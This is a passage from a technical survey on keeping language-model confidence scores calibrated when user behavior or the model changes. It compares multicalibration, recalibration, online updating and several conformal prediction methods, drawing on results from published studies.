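new ECE ≤ ε × Σ |c(g)| + average of |r(x)| over the old traffic.

Ye and Li prove a similar result for the average error. With free text, the last term can be large because users can change their behavior in many ways that no test on the list detects.

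One such change is in how much users know. By Tran's figures for Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy after a plainly stated proposal is about 71% if 80% of the proposals are correct and 52% if half are. Suppose an assistant designed for specialists becomes popular with beginners, and the share of correct proposals falls from 80% to 50%. A confidence of 71% would then be 19 points too high. Users may still make proposals as often as before, in which case counting group members would not reveal the change. A group defined as "the user proposes a wrong answer" would capture it exactly, but the system can't check whether a proposal is wrong. The operator could add a group for account type or stated expertise, if that predicts whose proposals are correct.

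A similar problem arises within topics. In the computer security example from Fedorova and colleagues, accuracy was 50% when the model had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% otherwise. If users began asking more ambiguous questions and the share of less accurate answers rose from about 39% to 80%, accuracy would fall to 58% while average confidence stayed at 76%. Adding groups based on the model's reasoning would prevent this mismatch, provided that accuracy within each group stayed the same.

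New behavior is also a problem. Users might start pasting in an answer from another chatbot and asking the assistant to improve it. These messages belong to the group "everyone" and perhaps to a few others, but the old labels include no examples of them, so the assistant's accuracy on them is unknown. If they make up 10% of traffic and the assistant is right on 40% of them while stating 70% confidence, they add at most 3 points to the overall ECE. The operator might overlook this, even though these users see confidence that is 30 points too high.

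Finally, someone may choose prompts deliberately. Detommaso and colleagues restrict their guarantee to prompts distributed like those in the calibration data and explicitly exclude adversarially generated prompts. An attacker can search for prompts that the model answers wrongly with 90% confidence and submit only those. Accuracy on that traffic would be zero, and no list of practical groups can prevent this. Ordinary users cause a milder form of the same selection when they rephrase a question until the confidence rises.

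If the change in user behavior is limited, so is the loss of accuracy. Suppose 90% of the answers given at confidence 0.90 are correct, these answers keep the same share of traffic, and no input becomes more than three times as common. The share of these answers that are wrong can then rise from 10% to at most 30%, so accuracy stays at or above 70%. This holds for any covariate shift of that size, whether or not it can be expressed in terms of the groups.

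### Updates to the model

A new version of the model answers the same prompts differently, so it changes the frequencies of prompt-and-answer pairs within every group. It may also change the confidence function. If the raw score is a token probability, the new version can give the same text a different score. The bound above assumes that f(x) stays fixed, so it does not cover this change. A separate calibrator that uses only the text keeps f(x) fixed, but the frequencies still change.

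Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, studied what happens to confidence as a model learns. They trained confidence estimators on early versions of three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Then, without new labels, they tested the estimators on versions saved later in the models' initial training.

Answers to most questions stay right or stay wrong from one version to the next, since a model tends to keep common facts and may never learn obscure ones. The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that one version answered correctly and another incorrectly. The table shows how often a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one on TriviaQA, which measures ranking rather than whether confidence matches accuracy. "Self-consistency" is the total probability the model gives to all wordings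 of its answer.

| Source of the confidence | Olmo 3 7B, all questions | Olmo 3 7B, changed questions | Olmo 3 32B, all questions | Olmo 3 32B, changed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency copied from an early version | 83% | 50% | 85% | 50% |
| Higher confidence for every later version | 53% | 63% | 55% | 71% |
| Estimator trained on early versions | 88% | 75% | 86% | 69% |
| Self-consistency, computed afresh | 88% | 73% | 90% | 81% |
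| Estimator trained on the tested versions | 89% | 80% | 90% | 83% |

The first row shows why an overall check is not enough after an update. Its confidence scores were computed for an old version's answers and use no information from the new ones. They still rank the new answers well across all questions, because most questions are about as hard as they were before. On questions where the model's knowledge changed, the scores do no better than chance.

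For the 32-billion-parameter model, the estimator trained on early versions also ranked the changed answers slightly worse than a rule of always trusting the later version. Training on several early versions instead of one helped for some models, most of all Marin 8B, where the figure for changed TriviaQA questions rose from 64% to 81%.

A separate calibrator that works well today may become less useful as the model it judges improves. Wang and colleagues tested a fixed verifier built on another model, Qwen3-8B. It did as well on the changed questions as an estimator trained on the tested versions of Olmo 3 7B, but fell further behind for the two stronger models. The verifier itself could answer fewer of those questions.

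Estimators also transferred better to later versions of a model than to earlier ones. For Olmo 3 7B, an estimator trained a tenth of the way through training ranked the final version's answers correctly 87% of the time, compared with 89% for one trained on the final version. An estimator trained on the final version ranked the early version's answers correctly only 67% of the time, compared with 86% for one trained on the early version. An operator who returns to an older model should therefore also restore its old calibrator. However, these were large changes during initial training, and updates to a finished chat model may affect confidence differently.

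Sometimes the change is not a covariate shift in practice, because the calibrator receives only part of x. If it receives a raw score and the results of a dozen group tests, a new model version can produce the same values with a different accuracy. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) extends multicalibration to such cases by letting the weights depend on the verdict as well as the input. If the list includes the weights for every possible new kind of traffic, rescaling the confidence further cannot lower the Brier score by more than 2√α on any of them, where α is the permitted squared error. For α = 0.0001, that limit is 0.02.

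In an invented example, versions A and B each give long answers half the time. Version A is right on 90% of its long answers and 50% of its short ones, while version B has the opposite pattern. If three quarters of the labels come from A, the calibrated confidence over all the labels is 0.80 for long answers and 0.60 for short ones. On B alone, the confidence is 30 points too high for long answers and 30 points too low for short ones. A constant confidence of 0.70 is calibrated on both versions and any mixture of them, but it doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

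If the system knows which version is running, it can treat each version as a group and keep the useful information about length. The stronger condition matters when the source of the change is hidden, but it can't cover every change. As Wu and colleagues point out, if the weights can pick out all the correct answers, only a confidence that always equals the verdict will satisfy the condition. Their theorem also covers a future version only if its weights are on the list or are a combination of weights on the list.

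### Few-shot recalibration

An operator may notice that a new kind of user has arrived before anyone has graded the answers. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) describe a method that adjusts confidence using a few unlabeled questions. It trains a second language model, the recalibrator, as follows:

1. Take labeled questions that someone has already sorted into domains, such as the 57 subjects of MMLU.
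2. Create thousands of artificial "slices" by mixing domains in random proportions, for instance 80% algebra and 20% virology.
3. For each slice, compute the main model's *precision curve*, which gives the accuracy among answers whose confidence is above each threshold.
4. Train the recalibrator to predict this curve from 20 questions drawn from the slice, without their answers. Estimates that are too high incur five times the penalty of estimates that are too low.

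The precision curve determines the accuracy in each confidence bin. Suppose 100 answers have a confidence above 0.7 and 80% of them are correct, while 60 of them have a confidence above 0.8 and 90% of those are correct. The 40 answers in between then include 80 − 54 = 26 correct ones, an accuracy of 65%, so the system would replace their confidence with 0.65.

The next table shows average ECE on new slices. XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, in 15 languages. Temperature scaling is a version of Platt scaling with only one constant.

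| Method | PaLM 2, MMLU | LLaMA-65B, MMLU | PaLM 2, XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.063 | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| Temperature scaling on all the training data | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.057 |
| Temperature scaling on 20 labeled questions from the slice | 0.079 | 0.120 | 0.094 |
| Recalibrator with 20 unlabeled questions | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.045 |
| True curve for the slice | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.011 |

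Recalibrating directly on 20 labels made the error worse because there were too few of them. The recalibrator could use 20 unlabeled questions to identify the slice and apply what it had learned about similar slices, but this gave only about a fifth to two fifths of the improvement that the true curve would have given.

The recalibrator also worked to some extent on unfamiliar domains. Li and colleagues held out ten XNLI domains and looked for a confidence threshold above which at least 90% of answers would be correct. The recalibrator's threshold met this target in 74% of the new slices, compared with 63% for a single curve based on all the training data.

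These experiments covered only multiple-choice questions and slices defined by subject, genre or language. For user behavior, the slices could be mixtures such as "80% proposals, 20% plain questions", and the 20 examples could be a user's recent messages. If a system can recognize proposals, multicalibration can correct the model's confidence on each message without knowing the mixture. Few-shot recalibration might improve on this when a single message reveals little but a series suggests, for example, that the user's guesses are unreliable. Few-shot recalibration can't detect a drop in the model's accuracy on familiar questions, because the questions would look the same.

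### Learning from feedback while running

Online multicalibration needs no assumption about future users or the next version of the model, because it keeps learning from verdicts. A simple rule shows how this is possible. Keep a running confidence c for one group, state it for each of the group's answers, and after each verdict replace c with

c + η × (Y − c),

where η is a small step such as 0.02. Since every change in c equals η × (Y − c), adding up all the changes gives

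Σ (Y − c) = (final c − initial c) / η.

The running confidence always stays between 0 and 1, so this total cannot exceed 1/η = 50 in absolute value. Over 1,000 answers, average confidence is therefore within 5 points of accuracy, whatever the users do. If the group's accuracy suddenly fell from 60% to 40%, the expected gap would shrink from 20 points to about 7 after 50 verdicts and below 3 after 100. However, c would typically wander by about 5 points even if nothing changed. A larger step would make c adapt faster but also wander more.

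This rule corrects only the average of a single group. Online multicalibration algorithms handle overlapping groups and every confidence level, but their guarantees limit only the total error. Most of that error could fall in the days after an update, so confidence can be unreliable in a particular week even when the average over the year is good.

The main obstacle for a chat service is getting verdicts. They arrive quickly when a program can run the model's code against tests, or when staff check every document the model processes, but many ordinary questions never receive a reliable verdict. If graders check a random 2% of answers, collecting the 100 verdicts in the example above requires 5,000 answers from that one group. Delays make the problem worse, because a system that receives verdicts a week late is always correcting for last week's users.

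### Relabeling on a schedule

The simplest remedy is to grade a fresh random sample at regular intervals. In the running example, 400 new labels would usually be enough to detect a drop in overall accuracy as large as the one that occurred. Rare groups again need targeted samples, because a random sample of 400 includes only about 20 answers from a group with 5% of the traffic.

Between samples, the operator can watch for changes without any labels. The group tests already run on every message, so the operator can easily see when their frequencies change and use the change to get the weights for the bound derived above. The operator could also train a classifier to distinguish old messages from new ones, as in propensity scoring. If the classifier can do this even among messages that pass exactly the same group tests, users have changed in a way the groups don't capture. That is a good reason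 to grade some of the new messages early, although it doesn't prove that the model's confidence has become miscalibrated.

After a model update, the operator needs new labels regardless of the schedule. When only the users have changed, old labels remain useful because the operator can reweight them to match the new traffic. They are less useful after an update because they apply to answers that the new version might not give. For single questions with known correct answers, the operator can run the new version on the old questions and grade its replies automatically. The choice of questions also matters. When Wang and colleagues applied estimators trained on trivia to biomedical questions, the estimators trained on the model versions being tested lost most of their advantage over those trained on earlier versions.

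Old conversations are harder to reuse because a message such as "No, that's wrong" responds to the old version's answer, and the new version might have given one the user would have accepted. Replaying the conversation would also present the old version's reply as the new version's own. The groups for objections and changed answers therefore need labels from new conversations, which are available only after the updated model is in use. Until enough labels accumulate, the operator could release the update to a small share of users, or not display a confidence level for these groups.

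## How does conformal prediction compare when user behavior shifts?

Multicalibration leaves an answer as it is and adjusts the probability attached to it. *Conformal prediction* instead changes the output so that it is right with a probability the operator chooses, such as 90%. The output may become a set of possible answers or a shortened answer. Its *coverage* is the share of cases in which the set contains the correct answer or the shortened answer contains no errors.

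### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, *split conformal prediction*, needs a finished model and a separate sample of labeled examples. For multiple-choice questions and a target of 90%, the procedure is:

1. Choose a score that is high for options the model considers unlikely. A common choice is 1 minus the model's probability for the option.
2. Compute the score of the correct option in each of the n labeled examples.
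3. Sort these scores and take the kth smallest as the threshold, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new question, output every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 1,000 labeled examples and a 90% coverage target, the threshold is the 901st smallest score, because 0.9 × 1,001 = 900.9, which rounds up to 901. If that score is 0.85, the output includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. This may be one option for an easy question and several for a hard one.

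The proof only involves counting. If the new question comes from the same source as the labeled ones, the score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it takes one of the lowest 901 places, and so falls at or below the threshold, is 901/1,001, or just over 90%. The argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that the labeled examples and the new one would be equally likely in any order. The guarantee then holds for any model, although a poor model produces larger sets. With fewer than nine labeled examples, k is larger than n, and the set has to include every option.

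The 90% coverage is an average over both new questions and the labeled samples the operator might have drawn. The coverage of a threshold set from one sample typically differs from 90% by about 1 point with 1,000 examples and about 3 points with 100.

### Removing claims until the rest is right

Open-ended answers have no list of options to choose from. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, therefore delete the doubtful parts of an answer:

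1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. Each claim receives a confidence score. The score that worked best counted how often the claim reappeared when GPT-4 answered the same question five more times.
3. For each labeled answer, the method finds the lowest safe cutoff, above which every remaining claim is correct.
4. The threshold is the kth smallest of these cutoffs, with k as before.
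5. In a new answer, the method deletes every claim that scores below the threshold and merges the rest into a text.

Mohri and Hashimoto hand-checked GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. For short biographies, filtering raised the share of answers without errors from less than a third to about 80%, and kept about half of the claims. For questions from web searches, it raised the share by about 15 points and removed about a quarter of the claims. They set each threshold on a random half of a dataset, only 25 answers. Coverage was close to the target on average, but its standard deviation across splits was about 9 points.

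An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no errors. Suppose each answer makes a single claim, 70% of the answers are right, and the confidence scores are pure noise. If the method deletes a random two thirds of the answers, users see a wrong answer in only 10% of exchanges. Coverage is therefore 90%, but only 70% of the answers users see are right.

For this reason, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, also measured how many outputs were not empty and how many of those were free of errors. They tested systems that give the model reference documents. When the target was high, filtering often left answers empty or without enough information to answer the question.

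### Why 90% on average is not 90% for everyone

Suppose coverage is 95% in the four fifths of exchanges where the user raises no objection, and 70% in the fifth where the user objects. Average coverage is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, which meets a 90% coverage guarantee. If objections rise to 60% of exchanges, average coverage falls to 80%, even though the model has not changed.

Ideally, coverage would be 90% for each individual input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates earlier proofs that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. For numerical predictions from continuous inputs, any method with this guarantee must output ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input. This is because a finite sample almost never contains the exact input, and without further assumptions,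 similar inputs provide no information about it. Prompts are discrete, but most long prompts never recur, so the practical difficulty is much the same.

Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker goal, 90% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of inputs. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99% coverage overall, because even if all the errors fell into one such group, they would affect at most a tenth of its cases. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. To get outputs of a practical size, an operator has to choose particular groups or make assumptions, as with multicalibration.

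### Thresholds for groups

If the groups do not overlap, the operator can compute a separate threshold for each, a method called *Mondrian conformal prediction*. With 50 labeled exchanges in which the user objected, the threshold for that group is the 46th smallest score. Coverage then stays at 90% however common objections become, as long as they remain similar to the labeled ones. But if the tests overlap, the operator would again have to treat every combination separately, and any combination with fewer than nine labels would produce prediction sets that include everything.

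*Multivalid* methods allow overlapping groups by applying the idea of multicalibration to thresholds. Multicalibration matches the stated confidence to the average verdict. A multivalid method instead matches the threshold to a quantile, in this case the value that 90% of the scores do not exceed:

P(score ≤ q(X) | q(X) = t, g(X) = 1) = 0.9, for every group g and every threshold t in use.

Here q(X) is the threshold for input X, and the score is the correct answer's score or, when the method filters text, the lowest safe cutoff. Patching works as before, except that each patch moves a threshold to the quantile observed in the group. The number of labels needed also grows as 1/ε³ in the worst case, if the scores are spread out enough.

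*Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that uses a fixed labeled sample and assumes that new inputs resemble it. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) presents one that processes examples in order and receives the correct answer after each prediction. With this feedback, its guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the examples.

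A third approach, from *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023), uses regression to set the threshold. The threshold is the sum of one constant for each group that an input belongs to, as confidence is in regression on the groups. The constants are chosen to minimize the *pinball loss*, which gives a quantile instead of an average. This loss is 0.9 times the difference between the score and the threshold when the score is above the threshold, and 0.1 times the difference when it is below. At the minimum, about 90% of the scores lie below the threshold.

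Jung and colleagues had already proposed a regression of this kind, but Gibbs and colleagues found in simulations that its coverage can be far too low, even with samples that seem large. They fix this by including the new input in the regression and trying out possible scores for it. Coverage in each group is then at least 90% and at most

90% + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × the group's share of the data).

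With 12 groups and 1,000 labels, coverage is between 90% and 93% for a group with 40% of the data. For a group with 5% of the data, the upper limit on coverage is above 100%, so the method might be far too cautious there. With 10,000 labels, the upper limit for that group is 92.4%. A randomized version has exactly 90% coverage in every group.

### Shifts that the groups can express

The guarantee of Gibbs and colleagues also applies to many changes in user behavior, for the same reason that multicalibration does. If the ratio of new to old frequencies is a weighted sum of the group tests, the coverage error in the new traffic is the same weighted sum of the old coverage errors. The randomized version makes each of those old errors zero. In the running example, where proposals rose from 40% to 80% of messages, coverage would stay at exactly 90%, whereas the bound on a multicalibrated score's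 calibration error doubles.

However, this comparison makes the conformal method look better than it is. Its 90% guarantee holds on average over possible labeled samples, but an operator has only one sample, and the errors for that sample may not be zero. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each threshold separately, so it corresponds to multiaccuracy, not multicalibration.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the coverage error with high probability for the particular sample used. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels and to the group's share of the data, so rare behavior needs more labels here too. The method also handles some shifts that change how the correct answer depends on the input.

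*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that the approach of Gibbs and colleagues requires the operator to specify the possible shifts in advance, and that the stronger guarantee can make the output sets larger. An operator who did not expect users to paste in answers from another chatbot would not have defined a group for that behavior.

### A different probability for each answer

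A fixed target of 90% can make an answer useless. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) gives the example of a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. For a 90% probability that what remained of GPT-3.5's answer contained no errors, the method had to delete nearly all of it. At 63%, the method could keep almost the whole answer.

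They therefore let the target vary. For each prompt, the method chooses a probability at which it expects to keep at least 70% of the claims, and shows the user that probability. The number is now a kind of stated confidence and has to be calibrated. Their guarantee is that, for any listed group and any listed range of probabilities,

share of filtered answers without errors = average probability shown.

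This guarantee is almost the definition of multicalibration. The main difference is that the guarantee holds on average over labeled samples. The groups in this work are topics or data sources, but an operator could group by user behavior instead.

Cherian and colleagues ran tests on medical questions over 100 random splits, each with 2,354 answers for calibration and 500 for testing. The probabilities shown ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed shares well. The method kept at least 70% of the claims in most answers, but a fixed target of 90% kept on average 24% of the claims with the score that Mohri and Hashimoto used and 39% with a learned combination of four scores.

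This is probably the most useful form of conformal prediction for a chat system, since it keeps most of the answer and still warns the user when the answer is doubtful. But its advantage depends on letting the probability vary, and the operator then faces the same problem of calibrating it by group.

### Weighting old examples

If the operator knows how user behavior has changed, one threshold can be enough. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) weights each labeled example by w(x), its new frequency divided by its old one. In the running example, the 1,000 labeled exchanges from before the change include 400 proposals with a weight of 2 and 600 other messages with a weight of 1/3, for a total weight of 1,000. A new proposal adds 2, bringing the total to 1,002. The threshold is the lowest score for which the labeled examples scoring at or below it have a combined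 weight of at least 0.9 × 1,002 = 901.8.

This restores 90% coverage on average over the new traffic, but not within each group. The theorem assumes a covariate shift. It also requires that every kind of input in the new traffic was possible in the old traffic, as *KMM-CP* (2026) states.

Large weights cause problems even when no inputs are wholly new. Suppose a behavior rises from 1% to 50% of traffic. Ten of the 1,000 labeled examples then have a weight of 50 each and carry half of the total weight. The effective sample size, commonly measured as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is only about 40. If a behavior rises from 0.5% to 60%, a new example of it has a weight of 120, which is more than a tenth of the 1,120 total for the labeled examples and the new one. The threshold is then infinite, and the output must include every possible answer or,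 when the method filters text, no claims at all.

For free text, the operator also has to estimate the weights. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) consider this infeasible for raw prompts, so in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* they convert each question into an embedding of 384 numbers and train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. This requires a batch of unlabeled new questions. They also replace the new example's own weight with the largest weight among the labeled examples, so that one extreme value cannot make the output useless.

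One study tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. With standard conformal prediction and a 90% coverage target, every model had pairs with coverage well below the target, and several models missed it on more than half of the pairs. Weighting raised the median coverage of every model and helped most where standard coverage had been lowest. It made the prediction sets only modestly larger.

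This method's guarantee allows coverage to fall below 90% by an amount that depends on how much the distribution of scores differs between the old and new questions. The operator cannot measure that amount without labels. As with clustering, an embedding that mainly reflects the subject could fail to capture a change in user behavior, such as users beginning to propose answers.

### Adjusting to feedback

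An operator who learns whether each output was right can adjust without knowing anything about the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep a running error rate a, which sets the threshold in place of the fixed 10%. After each output, they replace a with

a + γ × (0.1 − error),

where error is 1 if the output was wrong and 0 if it was right, and γ is a small step. A wrong output lowers a by 0.9γ, which makes the next outputs more cautious. A right output raises a by 0.1γ.

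These changes add up like those to the running confidence described earlier. With γ = 0.02, average coverage over 1,000 outputs is within 5 points of 90%, whatever the users do. As *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes, this guarantee is weaker than the usual one because it concerns only the average over the whole stream. A system could satisfy it by outputting every possible answer 90% of the time and nothing the other 10%.

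The average also doesn't protect any particular kind of user. In the earlier example, coverage of 95% without an objection and 70% after one averages out to the target, so the rule would leave the threshold unchanged. The method of Bastani and colleagues addresses this by tracking each group and threshold separately. Like online multicalibration, however, it needs the correct answers to arrive while the system is running, and few chat services have them.

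### Tests with changed settings and added errors

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, October 2026) shows how easily coverage can fail. Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the questions and models the same and changed only the *temperature* and *quantization* settings. Temperature controls how strongly the model's probabilities concentrate on its preferred option. Quantization stores the model's numbers with less precision to save memory. They tested eight small models on four datasets with 12 combinations of settings.

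In one case, the models answered MMLU-Pro questions with a low temperature and 4-bit quantization. Coverage averaged 90.2% when the labeled examples came from the same settings. When they came from the other settings, coverage averaged 63.9% and fell to 50.8% in the worst case. Low temperatures caused most of the failures, probably because they push the probability of every option except the most likely one toward zero. A correct answer ranked second then no longer passes a threshold learned at a higher temperature. The effect varied considerably between models and datasets, and coverage sometimes rose above the target.

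Some services let users control the temperature, which changes the model's token probabilities. A user's wording can also change them, and this matters more. In Kim and Kang's experiments, the average token probability of the same guess differed greatly between two prompts. Nobody seems to have measured the resulting coverage, but a threshold learned from one of these prompts is very unlikely to be right for the other.

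Doula and Mühlhäuser also tested a cautious remedy in which the operator computes a threshold for each combination of settings and always uses the largest. Coverage is then at least 90% for every combination, even if the active one is unknown. The same approach would work for behavior groups that a system cannot recognize reliably, but it would produce larger sets or shorter answers. It would not work for stated confidence, because always showing the lowest confidence of any group would be miscalibrated for the others. An operator who cares only about avoiding errors may therefore prefer a conformal method when the recognizer is poor.

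In one of two tests of claim filtering, Chen and colleagues used a threshold learned from GPT-4's answers to filter the answers of small open models. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most noticeably for mathematics and at high targets. This suggests that an operator should recompute the threshold after a model update.

They then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and the share of answers without errors dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the labeled examples brought the share back to the target. But many more answers were then empty, because the scores could not separate the false claims from the true ones, so the threshold had to rise. If the labeled examples contained too few false claims, the share of answers without errors stayed well below the target.

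A model that adopts a user's wrong guess may produce similar errors, since it can repeat a plausible falsehood. But the user did not object, propose an answer or change tone in any of these three sets of experiments. Lin and colleagues changed the subject matter, Doula and Mühlhäuser changed the settings, and Chen and colleagues changed the claims. The experiments show that conformal guarantees are fragile, but not how much they would weaken when users behave differently.

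### Both approaches on the same biographies

In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2025) applied calibration and conformal prediction to the same texts and groups. They asked two open models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, for biographies of 8,541 people who appear in a dataset of Google queries. Llama also split all the biographies into claims, 206,620 from its own texts and 297,714 from Mistral's, and an automated system checked the claims against Wikipedia.

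The groups came from five attributes: nationality, sex or gender, whether the person plays professional sports, whether they have an entry in the film database IMDb, and how many facts the database Wikidata lists about them. Single attributes and pairs gave 77 overlapping groups, each with at least 5% of the test data. Each of ten random splits used 80% of the people for calibration and 20% for testing.

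The calibration methods gave each claim a probability of being true. The table shows root-mean-square errors for Llama in percentage points. The raw score was the share of additional biographies that supported the claim.

| Method | Uses groups | Error over all claims | Error in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | 56.8 | 65.1 |
| Histogram binning | No | 9.4 | 27.8 |
| Platt scaling | No | 1.5 | 24.1 |
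| Standard patching (IGHB) | Yes | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Regression on the groups (GCULR) | Yes | 1.2 | 7.9 |

Histogram binning replaces the confidence at each level with the accuracy observed there, so it is patching with a single group. Platt scaling looks nearly perfect over all claims but is off by 24 points for the group of people from Europe or the Middle East with few facts in Wikidata. The five groups that gained most from multicalibration all contained people with few listed facts, who probably appear less often in the models' training data.

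The result was similar for both models and for two other raw scores, P(True) and a verbalized rating from 1 to 5. The typical error in the worst group was 24 to 27 points with Platt scaling and 7 to 8.5 points with regression on the groups. The Brier score over all claims also fell by 0.007 to 0.014, a larger improvement than modified patching made over ordinary scaling in the tests by Detommaso and colleagues. How well known a person is apparently provides information about accuracy that the raw scores miss.

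Liu and Wu used conformal prediction to filter each biography so that, with a chosen probability, every remaining claim was true. They compared two standard methods with versions that use the groups. They paired split conformal prediction with a multivalid version that patches its threshold, and quantile regression with a version that adds terms for the groups. All four methods reached the target on average, but in some cases the standard methods had an average coverage error of up to 10 points across the groups.

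Using the groups reduced this average error for both models and all three raw scores, but by much less than it had reduced calibration error. The next table shows coverage errors in percentage points for a target of 90%, averaged over the five groups that improved most and over the five with the least favorable change.

| Method and model | Most improved, without groups | Most improved, with groups | Least favorable, without groups | Least favorable, with groups |
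|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, Llama | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Split conformal, Mistral | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Quantile regression, Llama | 5.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Quantile regression, Mistral | 7.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The group versions improved coverage while keeping about as many claims per biography as the standard versions. Adding groups helped quantile regression more because it had larger errors to begin with, again for people with few listed facts.

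Liu and Wu suggest that the conformal problem may be harder, or that it had too little data. Calibration gets a label from every claim, while the conformal methods get only one safe cutoff from each biography. For Llama, the calibrators therefore learned from about 165,000 labels and the conformal methods from about 6,800, although claims about the same person are not independent. There was also less error left to correct. With only about 85 test biographies in the smallest groups, even perfect 90% coverage would appear to be off by 2 to 3 points on average.

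A second test, with only 683 people, supports the explanation based on the amount of data. Multicalibration still reduced the average error across groups, but the group versions of conformal prediction brought no improvement. Those versions had 546 biographies for calibration, and some groups contained only a few dozen of them.

The experiment favors multicalibration when labels are scarce and each answer contains many separately checkable claims. The advantage would mostly disappear for short answers, where each answer gives either method only one label. The two methods' errors also can't be compared directly, because calibration error for claims and coverage error for biographies measure different things. Liu and Wu drew the calibration and test data from the same population, so the experiment did not test either method under a shift.

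### The methods side by side

The choice between conformal filtering and a calibrated probability depends partly on the form of the answer. Filtering suits long answers because a system can delete a doubtful sentence and still leave something useful. If the answer is a single name, filtering can only show or withhold it, so a probability tells the user more. A system can also combine the two methods, as Cherian and colleagues do.

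The table assumes a coverage target of 90% for the conformal methods. The label count for multicalibration is the order of magnitude given earlier for 12 groups and an error of 0.05. The label counts for conformal prediction are based on the typical difference between actual and target coverage.

| Method | Output | Guarantee | Assumption when behavior shifts | Labels needed | Unseen behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
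| Multicalibrated confidence | Full answer with a probability | Confidence matches accuracy at every level in every listed group | Listed groups can express the shift | About 9,000 | Confidence may be too high or too low |
| Split conformal | Set of answers or filtered answer | 90% coverage on average | No shift | About 100 for 3 points, 1,000 for 1 point | Coverage may fall far below 90% |
| Group-conditional conformal | Set of answers or filtered answer | 90% coverage in every listed group | Listed groups can express the shift | With separate thresholds, about 100 per group for 3 points | Coverage may fall far below 90% for the new behavior |
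| Weighted conformal | Set of answers or filtered answer | 90% coverage on average over the new traffic | Covariate shift with known weights | More than split conformal if weights are uneven, plus unlabeled new prompts to estimate them | No guarantee, since old examples cannot represent it |
| Adaptive conformal | Set of answers or filtered answer | 90% coverage on average over time | None | Feedback after every output | Extra errors until the threshold adjusts |

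## Can a user safely act on confidence that is calibrated by group?

Someone who sees a multicalibrated confidence still has to decide whether to rely on the answer. Suppose that accepting a correct answer saves a user 7 minutes of checking, while accepting a wrong one wastes 13 minutes. If the answer is correct with probability p, accepting it gains on average

7p − 13(1 − p) = 20p − 13 minutes.

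Accepting an answer has positive expected value when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is above 0.65. In general, the threshold is the loss from accepting a wrong answer divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from accepting a correct one.

In the running example, the assistant states 0.70 for every answer, so this user accepts them all. But when the user has proposed an answer, only 60% of the assistant's answers are correct, and accepting one loses a minute on average. Accepting everything therefore gains 1,400 minutes on the 600 exchanges without a proposal and loses 400 minutes on the other 400. Group-wise calibration lowers the stated confidence to 0.60 after proposals, so the user checks those answers and keeps the 1,400 minutes.

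The correction helps only users whose threshold lies in the right range. With a threshold of 0.50, a user should accept every kind of answer in the example, and with a threshold of 0.90, none. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derive the loss from a wrong confidence. It is zero if the stated confidence and the true rate fall on the same side of the threshold. Otherwise, it is

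(gain + cost) × |true rate − threshold|,

which gives 20 × 0.05 = 1 minute for each answer after a proposal.

In tests on six pretrained models and 14 hate-speech datasets, the formula accounted for 88% of the variation in how much recalibration improved decisions. Ordinary measures of calibration error, such as ECE, predicted it poorly.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues also bound the loss that remains when confidence is calibrated overall but mixes answers with different chances of being correct. If V is the variance of those chances at confidence p, and t is the threshold, the average loss per answer is at most

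½ × (gain + cost) × (√(V + (p − t)²) − |p − t|).

In the running example, V is 0.009 if every answer in a row of the table has that row's accuracy. The bound is then 0.57 minutes per answer, and the actual loss is 0.40. The bound is largest when confidence is close to the threshold, so grouping can matter most there. In the hate-speech tests, a group-wise correction improved decisions more than ordinary recalibration did. Fine-tuning the model improved them further but took more computation.

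An operator rarely knows each user's threshold. In a blog post on calibration for decision-making, Jessica Hullman describes a theoretical result that multicalibrated predictions can be used with many different loss functions and do nearly as well as the best rule from a given class trained for each one. But she doubts that many practical problems have enough data for this.

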